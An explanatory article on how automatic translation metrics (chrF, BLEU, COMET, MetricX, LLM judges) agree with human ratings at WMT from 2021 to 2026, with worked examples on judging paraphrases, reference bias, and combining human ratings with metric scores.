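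Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, compared the assessments of trained metrics and an LLM judge with readers' preferences. They used the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, about 8,000 words each, in the published English translation and in a version by AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Two keen readers of fiction read both versions of each opening, then compared them in passages of about 300 words. The readers chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%. They correctly guessed which version was the AI's in only 17 of 30 cases, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the result.

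Every automatic method rated the machine version better on average:

| Method | Human translation | Machine translation | Agreement with readers (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
| MetricX-24 without a reference (lower is better) | 5.67 | 5.18 | −0.22 |
| LiTransProQA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |

LiTransProQA scores a translation by having an LLM answer a list of questions about it. Its near-perfect score for the machine version is not independent evidence, because the AI agents had used a modified version of the same questions to review and revise their drafts. The agents did not use CometKiwi or MetricX in this way, yet the agreement of these two metrics with readers was also negative.

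The readers' comments suggest that literal wording was part of the problem. In a novel by Wiesław Myśliwski, the machine translation read "his eyes no longer come together in seeing" where the human translator wrote "your eyes can't make out the world". Half of the comments criticizing the machine versions mentioned sentence structure. A metric that compares each passage with the source could easily score the more literal translation higher.

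The readers judged only the English, so they could not penalize a human translator for straying from the original, as a source-based metric might. They chose the same version of a passage only 64% of the time, which limits how well any metric could match them. For one novel, *Hooked*, both readers consistently preferred the machine translation to the human one, choosing it in 88% of comparisons.

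## Which family agrees best with human judges now?

As of late 2026, the strongest LLM judges agree best with human ratings. The order of the other families keeps changing. Trained metrics did best among them for several years, n-gram and embedding metrics overtook them in 2025, and in 2026 chrF and COMET-22 performed almost equally well. The order also depends on which translation systems are included. A metric can do well in these comparisons and still penalize correct paraphrases.

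### 2021 to 2024: trained metrics lead

WMT's main comparison of metrics in these years used expert MQM ratings, and trained metrics agreed with them well. In the 2024 task, this still held for translations produced by LLMs.

The conditions of the 2024 task suited trained metrics. It covered only three translation directions (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese), and each segment was a single sentence. Developers had trained their metrics mostly on single sentences, using ratings from earlier years of the same competition.

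### 2025: the simple metrics come back

In 2025 the task covered 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai, and used paragraphs as segments. Raters used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for the other two.

At the segment level, a metric gets a pair of translations of the same passage right if it agrees with the rater that one is better or that the two are equal. Most metrics produce scores with many decimal places and almost never tie exactly, so each metric gets a margin within which two scores count as equal, set to give that metric its best result. This is called tie calibration. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, cite evidence that it is unreliable, and they work only at the system level.

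At the system level, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value p_h for the claim that the first system is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. A small p-value is strong evidence for the claim, and one near 1 points the other way. Then:

SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |p_h − p_m|

Suppose p_h is 0.02, so people clearly favour the first system. A metric with p_m = 0.30 scores 0.72, and one that rates the second system clearly higher, with p_m = 0.95, scores 0.07. If people can barely separate the systems (p_h = 0.45) and the metric rates the second slightly higher (p_m = 0.55), it scores 0.90, whereas ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0.

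Lavie and colleagues report these averages over the 14 pairs with references:

| Metric | Family | Uses a reference? | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Embedding | Yes | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | N-gram | Yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | Yes | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| spBLEU | N-gram | Yes | 0.551 | 0.784 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | LLM judge | Yes | 0.549 | 0.846 |
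| BLEU | N-gram | Yes | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained | Yes | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | LLM judge | No | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| sentinel-cand | Trained | No | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.352 | 0.833 |

The simple metrics have a small lead at the segment level, where YiSi-1 beat COMET-22 by 0.019, or about two pairs in every hundred. At the system level, chrF beat COMET-22 by 0.080, which is harder to dismiss.

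GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other metric but did worse on single passages than sentinel-cand, a deliberately handicapped metric that reads only the translation. Ties may be part of the reason. Another handicapped metric, sentinel-src, reads only the source, so it always predicts a tie between translations of the same passage. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.193, which suggests that raters gave equal scores in about 19% of pairs. An LLM judge that answers in round numbers such as 85 and 90 also produces many ties, and about four in five of them would be wrong. Tie calibration can't correct these because it only merges scores that differ slightly. Averaging over many passages removes the problem, which would fit Claude 4's 0.833 at the system level. Lavie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

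Comparing the families also means comparing metrics that use a reference with metrics that don't. TASER, an LLM judge, had a segment-level accuracy of 0.549 with a reference and 0.499 without one. With a reference, it was within 0.01 of YiSi-1 at the segment level and well ahead of it at the system level.

### Why did the simple metrics do so well?

The gap between chrF and COMET-22 was almost the same under ordinary pairwise accuracy (0.783 to 0.701), so WMT's way of measuring agreement did not cause it. WMT's measure, SPA, estimates a system's score by averaging its segment scores, which is technically the wrong way to compute corpus-level BLEU or chrF. Ordinary pairwise accuracy doesn't need this shortcut.

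A better explanation for the system-level gap is that some of the translation systems were tuned on the metrics or used them to select translations, which can raise their scores above what their quality deserves. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic rankings might favour systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among candidate translations.

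Lavie and colleagues tested the effect by recalculating system-level agreement on a smaller set of systems, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, whose developers were very unlikely to have tuned them on metrics:

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
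| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22's deficit against chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Sentinel-cand gained the most. Since it never receives the source, the tuned systems must have been producing text that trained metrics score highly regardless of the source. That fits the concern that trained metrics learn to reward particular wording.

Tuning cannot fully explain the result, because COMET-22 still did not overtake chrF. Removing systems also changes the test in other ways, and several small LLM judges did worse on the reduced set (Command R7B fell from 0.568 to 0.478). Lavie and colleagues did not repeat the analysis at the segment level, where the simple metrics did most surprisingly well.

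The way WMT selected systems for the test may have further hurt the results of trained metrics. WMT used automatic metrics to decide which outputs people would rate, with some priority for small open-weight systems. This made systems that had learned to inflate their metric scores more likely to be included, and weak systems that the metrics had correctly scored low more likely to be left out. Both effects would lower the measured agreement with human judges for the metrics used in the selection and for similar metrics.

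Lavie and colleagues suggest several other causes without testing them. An automatic difficulty estimator had chosen hard source texts, the segments were longer and fewer than in the past, and the translations covered more languages and varied more in quality. Long segments could help n-gram metrics because some of the noise from harmless rewording averages out within a paragraph. Trained metrics gain less from this because they are less noisy on single sentences, and they also have to handle longer input than most of their training examples.

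Besides the confusion over Egyptian Arabic, the added languages brought other errors, such as systems writing Serbian in the Latin script when the task required Cyrillic. The n-gram metrics' good results did not come from spotting the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues checked how well each metric identified translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On Serbian, chrF reached 17%, COMET-22 42%, Claude 4 73% and a second human rater 86%. On Bhojpuri, chrF reached 36%, COMET-22 30% and Claude 4 61%.

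WMT used chrF to pick the half of the passages that people rated, which might have helped chrF in particular. The filter guarantees that the translations of each passage differ in their characters, so chrF can give them different scores. It could equally have hurt chrF, because a character-matching metric is most likely to mark down a correct translation when wording varies. Nobody rated the other half, so the net effect is unknown. Reference quality also mattered, because n-gram and embedding metrics did much worse on language pairs with mediocre references.

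### How the mix of systems favours some metrics

Tuning on metrics is only one way the choice of systems affects which metric wins. Shayegh and colleagues studied a more general one, using the MQM data from 2023 and 2024. They separated adequacy errors, which distort the meaning of the source, from fluency errors, which make the translation ungrammatical or unnatural. The total MQM score, which WMT uses as its gold standard, is the sum of the two penalties. For 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so a single score cannot match both rankings.

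The total follows whichever penalty varies more between systems. Take three invented systems:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| F | 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The systems differ by up to 4 points on adequacy and by only 1 on fluency. A metric that measured only adequacy would rank all three pairs in the same order as the total score, while one that measured only fluency would get all three wrong. A different set of systems could reverse this result.

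In the real data, the variance of the adequacy penalty between systems averaged 0.36, against 0.12 for fluency. The total penalty agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of system pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%. Most current metrics favour adequacy over fluency, and this improves their results on WMT's test.

Part of this reflects the judgment of experts, who may penalize adequacy errors more heavily. To isolate the part that comes from the choice of systems, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system's output, separately for each type of error. This cancels out how heavily the raters penalize that type. The ratio was 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the systems themselves differed much more in adequacy. When the researchers kept the raters' scoring rules but replaced the systems with synthetic ones designed to differ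 mainly in fluency, the total score agreed with the fluency ranking on 82% of pairs and with the adequacy ranking on only 62%.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that synthetic systems are unrepresentative. They keep the real systems and give them unequal weights instead. Their measure of the balance is

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

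A β of 1 means the systems differ only in adequacy. The β calculated from the variances that Shayegh and colleagues published ranges from about 0.69 (English-German and English-Spanish, 2024) to 0.88 (Chinese-English, 2023). The test therefore changes unintentionally from year to year.

An evaluator chooses a target β, and an algorithm finds the most nearly equal system weights that achieve it. Each pair of systems then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. β must stay between the lowest and highest values for any two systems in the set, so some targets are impossible. Weighting can't create a test of fluency if no two systems differ mainly in fluency. In trials with artificially modified metrics, the weights controlled the balance and preserved agreement with MQM better than the synthetic systems did.

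Shayegh and Kazemi want evaluators to choose β deliberately and do not recommend a particular value. Nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems, so they see no neutral balance to restore.

The balance between adequacy and fluency probably affects how much agreement with human judges a metric loses by penalizing free translation. Free wording often improves fluency, so penalizing it lowers agreement only a little when the systems differ mostly in adequacy. Neither study tested rewordings, though. Researchers also can't easily repeat the analysis on recent data, because ESA annotators don't classify errors and their scores can't be divided into adequacy and fluency.

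### 2026: LLM judges lead on single passages too

For its 2026 metrics task, WMT announced post-edited references or pseudo-references, with contrastive ESA scores as the gold standard.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, which develops translation models, reproduces the official results for eight priority language directions. The segment-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), is new. For pairs of translations shown on the same screen, it correlates the gap between their human scores with the gap between their metric scores. Unlike the 2025 measure, it accounts for the size of the gaps. The last column averages the two levels.

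| Metric | Family | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | N-gram | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | N-gram | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
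| xCOMET-XXL | Trained | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |
| CometKiwi | Trained | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

None of the LLM judges in the table used a reference. The two strongest beat chrF by about 0.03 on whole systems and by more than 0.13 on single passages, where LLM judges had done badly the year before. Newer models are an obvious reason for the improvement. The new measure may be another, because it no longer counts every tie as an error, which helps a judge that often gives two translations the same score. The segment-level figures for the two years are on different scales, so 0.736 can't be compared with YiSi-1's 0.558.

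Model size matters less than the table might suggest. The official findings paper is subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. This presumably refers to models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, which WMT planned to run as baselines, not to the Llama judge in the table, which ranked below chrF.

Among the older families, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF on single passages but behind it on systems. BERTScore, which had been third on single passages in 2025, fell below both, and the reason is unclear from these results.

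The references may have helped chrF. Post-edited references tend to favour metrics that compare surface wording, as *LocQE* found on commercial data. Pseudo-references raise a different problem. Kanojia and colleagues describe their use as circular, because the metrics that select them are closely related to the metrics that then score systems against them. They tried to limit this by relying mainly on MetricX, which is not related to COMET.

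SPA also makes system rankings look better than they are, because it gives nearly full credit for pairs of systems that neither people nor the metric can separate. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked 38 systems across all 16 language pairs by chrF against their pseudo-references, Kendall's τ was 0.63, which means chrF ordered about 81% of system pairs as people did.

### Why chrF can rank systems well and still reject paraphrases

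A metric that marks down every rewording can still rank systems well. The following scores are invented, for a metric that relies on overlap with the reference:

| Output | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, close to the reference | 95 | 90 |
| Correct, reworded | 95 | 40 |
| One serious error, close to the reference | 50 | 70 |
| One serious error, reworded | 50 | 20 |

N-gram overlap metrics are unreliable for judging whether a rewording is acceptable, because they often score a correct rewording below an incorrect translation that stays close to the reference.

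Now suppose a strong system makes a serious error in 10% of its sentences and a weak one in 50%, and both reword half of their output, whether or not it contains an error. Human scores average 90.5 for the strong system and 72.5 for the weak one. The metric's scores average 63 and 55, so it ranks the systems correctly.

The metric even looks reasonable on single sentences. When one system translates a sentence correctly and the other gets it wrong, the metric picks the correct translation 75% of the time. But it fails whenever the correct translation is reworded and the wrong one is close to the reference, and only then, which a benchmark reporting just the 75% would not show.

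The ranking is right only because the two systems reword equally often. If r is the share of sentences a system rewords and e the share with a serious error, its average metric score is

90 − 50r − 20e

If the strong system's rewording rate rose from 50% to 70%, its score would fall to 53, below the weak system's 55, although people would rate it the same. In this example, the ranking reverses once the strong system rewords over 16 percentage points more often than the weak one.

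chrF's SPA of 0.890 is therefore compatible with a metric that marks down every paraphrase. It shows that, on the systems in that test, differences in rewording were too small or too evenly spread to hide most of the differences in quality. The direct evidence on paraphrases comes from controlled tests, such as the one by Dahan and colleagues.

Neural metrics can also do well on average and still misjudge individual translations. Kanojia and colleagues ran xCOMET on translations that people had rated at WMT 2025. It marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72, and for some Asian languages it marked about 40 times as many as people did. Most of the spans it marked were therefore in text that a human rater had accepted. Its error counts correlated only weakly with the human scores (−0.14, compared with −0.69 for the errors that people marked).

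Neural metrics are least reliable among good translations, where most choices between two correct wordings arise. Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that raters scored highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs and correlated its human score with each metric's score. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

Human raters are inconsistent on single passages too. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them into a gold standard, but the individual annotators agreed with it on only 54.7% of pairs. *TransRubric*, the team's LLM judge, agreed with it on 59.9%, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved. The comparison probably favours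 the annotators, because the gold standard came from their scores.

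## How should a correct but different translation be judged in practice?

An evaluator can score the same translations with an n-gram metric and a neural metric and use the disagreements to decide which ones to examine. A correct rewording and a fluent mistake can get the same pair of scores, so the evaluator has to compare each of these translations with the source to tell which it is.

### What each combination of scores suggests

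In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to other translations of the same text, because raw scores vary with the metric, the language and the settings. The table can be read the same way when comparing one whole system with another.

| N-gram score | Neural score | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A correct translation close to the reference; one wrong detail in matching wording; an error that the reference shares | Compare names, numbers, dates and negations with the source |
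| High | Low | An error that the neural metric caught; an overly literal translation; a language that the neural metric handles badly | Examine the few words that differ from the reference |
| Low | High | A good paraphrase; a fluent error or omission; the wrong language; output tuned to the neural metric | Run a language detector, ask how the developers built the system, then compare with the source |
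| Low | Low | A bad translation; an idiomatic one that both metrics mark down; a faulty reference | Compare both the translation and the reference with the source |

A correct rewording typically gets a low n-gram score and a high neural score. Against the reference "The committee postponed the vote until next week", BLEU gives 20 to "The panel put off the ballot until next week" and 7 to the same sentence with "last week" instead. Both scores are low, and a neural metric that is insensitive to dates would give both sentences a high score.

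High scores on both metrics don't prove that a translation is accurate either. The incorrect "The committee postponed the vote until last week" scored higher than the correct rewording on both BLEU and the illustrative BERTScore.

When the n-gram and neural scores are both low, the translation is usually bad, but idioms are an exception. If the reference translates an idiom literally, a natural translation shares few words with it, and many neural metrics also score the literal version higher.

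### Comparing the translation with the source

Judging a different translation requires a bilingual person or a strong LLM with access to the source, the surrounding document and any instructions about terminology or style. The judge decides whether the translation needs correcting, regardless of how much it differs from another translation. WMT defined this standard for a 2026 task on detecting error-free segments. A segment passes if it needs no corrections to read fluently and agree factually with the source, and has no problems of style, register or regional convention. Participants could not use reference translations.

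By this standard, an evaluator judges each change in "The panel put off the ballot until next week" separately. "Put off" is fine in most registers. "Panel" is wrong if the client's glossary requires "committee". "Ballot" is a small error if the document shows that members voted by a show of hands. Writing "last week" instead of "next week" would be wrong whatever the rest of the sentence looks like.

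Some source sentences are ambiguous, such as "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's. Gain and colleagues, who give this example, argue that a translation should keep the ambiguity where the target language allows it naturally, and that choosing one reading without support from the context adds information. A rater should therefore look for evidence in the document before marking an error.

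An LLM judge can do the first pass, but the evaluator should test it on a few dozen pairs with known answers. Each pair should contain a correct rewording in the target language and a version with a minimal error. Published tests of this kind don't cover the newest models. If the prompt includes a reference, it should describe the reference as one possible translation. A bilingual person should then check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it accepted the translation.

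### Do raters favour the wording of a reference?

Raters who don't know the source language can compare a translation with a reference instead, which is cheaper and lets many more people do the rating. But they may mark down correct wording because it differs from the reference, as BLEU does.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had four groups of five English speakers rate the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations. Each group used a different professional translation as its reference and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation conveyed. The groups' average ratings were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

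Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters. For example, raters gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average of 3.4 when their reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Two raters also agreed slightly more when they shared a reference (Cohen's κ of 0.197) than when they didn't (0.163).

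Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found errors in this analysis. The confidence intervals were too narrow, partly because the calculation kept too small a share of the resampled values. After correction, the intervals for the two κ values overlap. They also noted that the individual averages of raters who shared a reference differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups. Their own experiment with crowd workers found no significant evidence of reference bias.

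Comparing 0.97 with 0.76 understates the evidence that the reference affects ratings, because an average over five raters should vary much less than one rater's average. Given the within-group spreads that Ma and colleagues report, the highest and lowest of four group averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points if the reference had no effect, so a gap of 0.76 is hard to attribute to chance.

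The choice of reference probably changes human ratings, but the reason is unclear. Raters do not necessarily reward shared wording, since the reference that led to the highest ratings gave the lowest BLEU score (0.106), and the one that led to the lowest ratings gave nearly the highest BLEU score (0.165).

Fomicheva and Specia's recommendation to rate against the source, as MQM and ESA do, is sound even if their evidence of bias is weaker than they thought. A rater who sees only the reference cannot detect its mistakes. The five bilingual raters in their study agreed with one another about as often (0.190) as raters who shared a reference.

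### Rating several translations side by side

Contrastive ESA shows translations side by side, which makes it easier for a bilingual rater to see that two different wordings are both acceptable. Raters score in steps of five points, and Zouhar and colleagues define a score of 85 or more as complete transfer of meaning in perfectly natural language, with little or no proofreading needed. Awkward phrasing that leaves the message intact is a minor error, and incorrect or unsupported information is a major one. A translation in the wrong language scores 0.

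The clearer instructions help even without the side-by-side display. In a small trial with one translation on screen, two raters differed by 13.4 points on average under the new instructions and 15.9 under the old ones. In the main trial, most of the time saved came from showing two translations instead of one. Raters disagreed least with three, and four took longer than three. When Zouhar and colleagues asked raters how many translations they could handle at most, the answers ranged from two to four. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless gave experts eight English-to-Russian translations of each segment at once, with examples of major and minor errors specific to that language pair.

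Showing evaluators several translations together could disadvantage one that differs from the others. Zouhar and colleagues compared a system's scores when its neighbours on screen were similar to it, as measured by chrF, with its scores when they were dissimilar. Similar neighbours lowered the score by 0 to 0.4 points with three translations on screen and by 0.5 to 1.1 points with four, so unusual wording does not seem to lose points for standing out. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, but assigning systems to screens at random spreads this effect evenly.

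When two systems are compared, their translations should appear on the same screen. With three translations per screen, scores differed by an average of 12.9 points within a screen and 17.8 points between screens. Some of the extra difference is probably drift in the rater's standards.

### A system that loses 4 BLEU points

Suppose a developer tests two systems on 2,000 paragraphs, each with one human reference, and gets these invented scores:

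| | System X | System Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 36.0 | 32.0 | −4.0 |
| COMET-22 | 0.830 | 0.851 | +0.021 |

The developer should first rule out mechanical causes, such as empty lines, wrong-language output or different software settings. The developer should also look at the parts of the BLEU score. If Y's output is 10% shorter than the references and X's is not, the brevity penalty alone would cut 36.0 to 32.2. Nearly the whole loss would then come from length, and the developer would need to check whether Y is concise or omits content.

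The second step is to ask whether COMET was used to build Y, including to choose among its candidate translations. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. Switching to a closely related metric doesn't solve the problem. At WMT 2025, leaving out the metric-tuned systems improved the results of both COMET-22 and the Polycand metrics, which are similar to COMET-22 in architecture and training.

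The same conflict can arise with LLM judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several translations, has LLMs compare them in pairs, and keeps the overall winner. A similar LLM judge would probably favour this system's output, because judges like it chose that output in the first place.

Suppose Y's developers used neither COMET nor a relative of it. The third step is to ask whether the differences are large enough to matter. Lavie and colleagues calculated two thresholds for each metric, pooling 14 language pairs from WMT 2025:

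| Metric | Difference that is probably significant on the metric itself | Difference that probably goes with a significant difference in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| spBLEU | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| BERTScore | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

"Probably" means with 80% confidence. The first threshold concerns only whether the metric's ranking would hold on a different sample of test passages, and a consistent penalty for rewording easily passes that test. The BLEU figure is higher than the 0.5 points that researchers commonly treat as meaningful.

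For the second threshold, Lavie and colleagues tested whether the human scores of each pair of systems differed significantly, then fitted a curve that estimates the chance of a significant difference from the size of the gap in metric scores. They also counted a metric as right when it ranked two systems the opposite way from raters but the difference in human scores was not significant, so the thresholds may be slightly lenient.

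Both differences between X and Y exceed the second threshold. Taken literally, the BLEU difference implies at least an 80% chance that X is significantly better, and the COMET-22 difference implies the same for Y, but both can't be true. The thresholds describe all pairs of systems at WMT 2025, whereas X and Y belong to the smaller group on which the metrics disagree, and nobody has calculated thresholds for that group. Thresholds pooled across languages may also be inaccurate for a particular language, because BLEU scores depend heavily on how the language forms words.

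By these thresholds, a 4-point BLEU gap is too large to ignore as noise, so the developer should investigate it, but it doesn't justify rejecting Y. A gap below the threshold would not show that the systems are equally good. Lavie and colleagues say their figures are no reason to skip significance tests or human evaluation.

The fourth step is to have a bilingual person read the 50 or so paragraphs where BLEU most favours X and COMET most favours Y. This shows whether Y paraphrases well, leaves things out or invents details. It can't show which system is better overall, because these paragraphs are not typical.

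For that, the developer needs ratings of randomly chosen paragraphs. Suppose bilingual raters score 200 of them with contrastive ESA, seeing X's translation, Y's translation and the human reference unlabelled and in random order. At 53.7 seconds per translation, rating each one once takes about nine hours. Rating the reference also shows whether it is good enough to justify using BLEU.

### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

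Suppose the raters score Y 1.5 points above X on average, and the difference between the two systems has a standard deviation of 20 points across paragraphs. The margin of error is then about ±2.8, so X could still be better. The developer also has COMET scores for the 1,800 unrated paragraphs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows how to use those scores without assuming that COMET is accurate.

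Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, estimates Y's lead as

λ × (average metric lead on unrated paragraphs) + average over rated paragraphs of (human lead − λ × metric lead)

The factor λ converts the metric's scale into the human one and sets how much weight the metric gets. If λ is 0, only the human ratings count. Suppose Y's COMET lead is 0.022 on the unrated paragraphs and 0.010 on the rated ones, and λ is 60. The estimate is 60 × 0.022 + (1.5 − 60 × 0.010) ≈ 2.2 points. This is higher than the 1.5 points from human ratings alone because Y's smaller COMET lead on the rated paragraphs suggests that they happened to be less favourable to Y than the rest.

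If COMET or BLEU scores Y too low by the same amount on average in both sets of paragraphs, the error cancels because it enters the first term with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. For a fixed λ, the estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the metric is. This holds even if Y's developers used the metric in training, although the metric might then be less useful.

How useful the metric is depends on r, the correlation between the human lead and the metric's lead across paragraphs. With L rated and U unrated paragraphs and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

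r² × U / (L + U)

If r is 0.5, the variance falls by 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, and the 200 rated paragraphs give the precision of about 258. The margin of error shrinks to ±2.4, so an estimate of 2.2 is still not conclusive. If the developer gets another 200 paragraphs rated and the estimate holds, the margin falls to about ±1.8 and Y's lead is significant. Y is then the better system despite scoring 4 BLEU points lower, unless the raters' marks reveal a kind of error that matters more to users than the average.

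When unrated paragraphs are plentiful, r² is also roughly the share of ratings saved, so Gao and colleagues propose comparing metrics by their average r² over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means an evaluator needs about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a metric that consistently ranks translations backwards can save work. They tested the method on six WMT datasets and found that rating both systems on the same passages was generally more efficient than rating them on different ones. For small samples, they offer a version that does not assume normally distributed estimates.

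The method needs a random sample of rated paragraphs. If the developer had sent raters only the 50 largest disagreements, the bias in those paragraphs would differ from the bias elsewhere and would not cancel. The WMT 2025 ratings have a similar limitation, because the organisers chose the passages on which systems' outputs differed most.

### Languages that neural metrics handle badly

For languages with little training data, a high neural score is weaker evidence of a good paraphrase. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), a study of translation models for African languages, illustrates how much the choice of metric matters. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* compares a model of 0.8 billion parameters with Qwen3.5, which has 122 billion, on the FLORES-200 test set:

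| Metric | Small model minus Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|
| COMET-22 | −0.0001 (not significant) |
| SSA-COMET, a version of COMET for African languages | +0.0413 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | −0.548 |
| chrF++ | +3.30 |
| spBLEU | +3.95 |

Four metrics favour the small model, while COMET-22 detects no difference. Because the n-gram metrics agree with two neural ones, COMET-22 is probably wrong, although only human ratings could confirm this. An evaluator who used COMET-22 as the only neural metric would have attributed the n-gram gain to wording alone.

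The accuracy of LLM judges also varies by language. When Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics spot the worst translations, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 74% for Serbian but only 39% for Bhojpuri, where a second human rater reached 78%. The automatic filter that chose systems for human rating had also flagged no major problem with systems that wrote in the wrong language or script.

In these languages, the evaluator should run a language detector first, report chrF beside a neural metric trained on the language or its relatives, and spend more of the budget on human ratings. If bilingual raters are scarce, native speakers who compare the translation with a reference are a reasonable substitute, as long as someone who knows the source language has checked the reference first.
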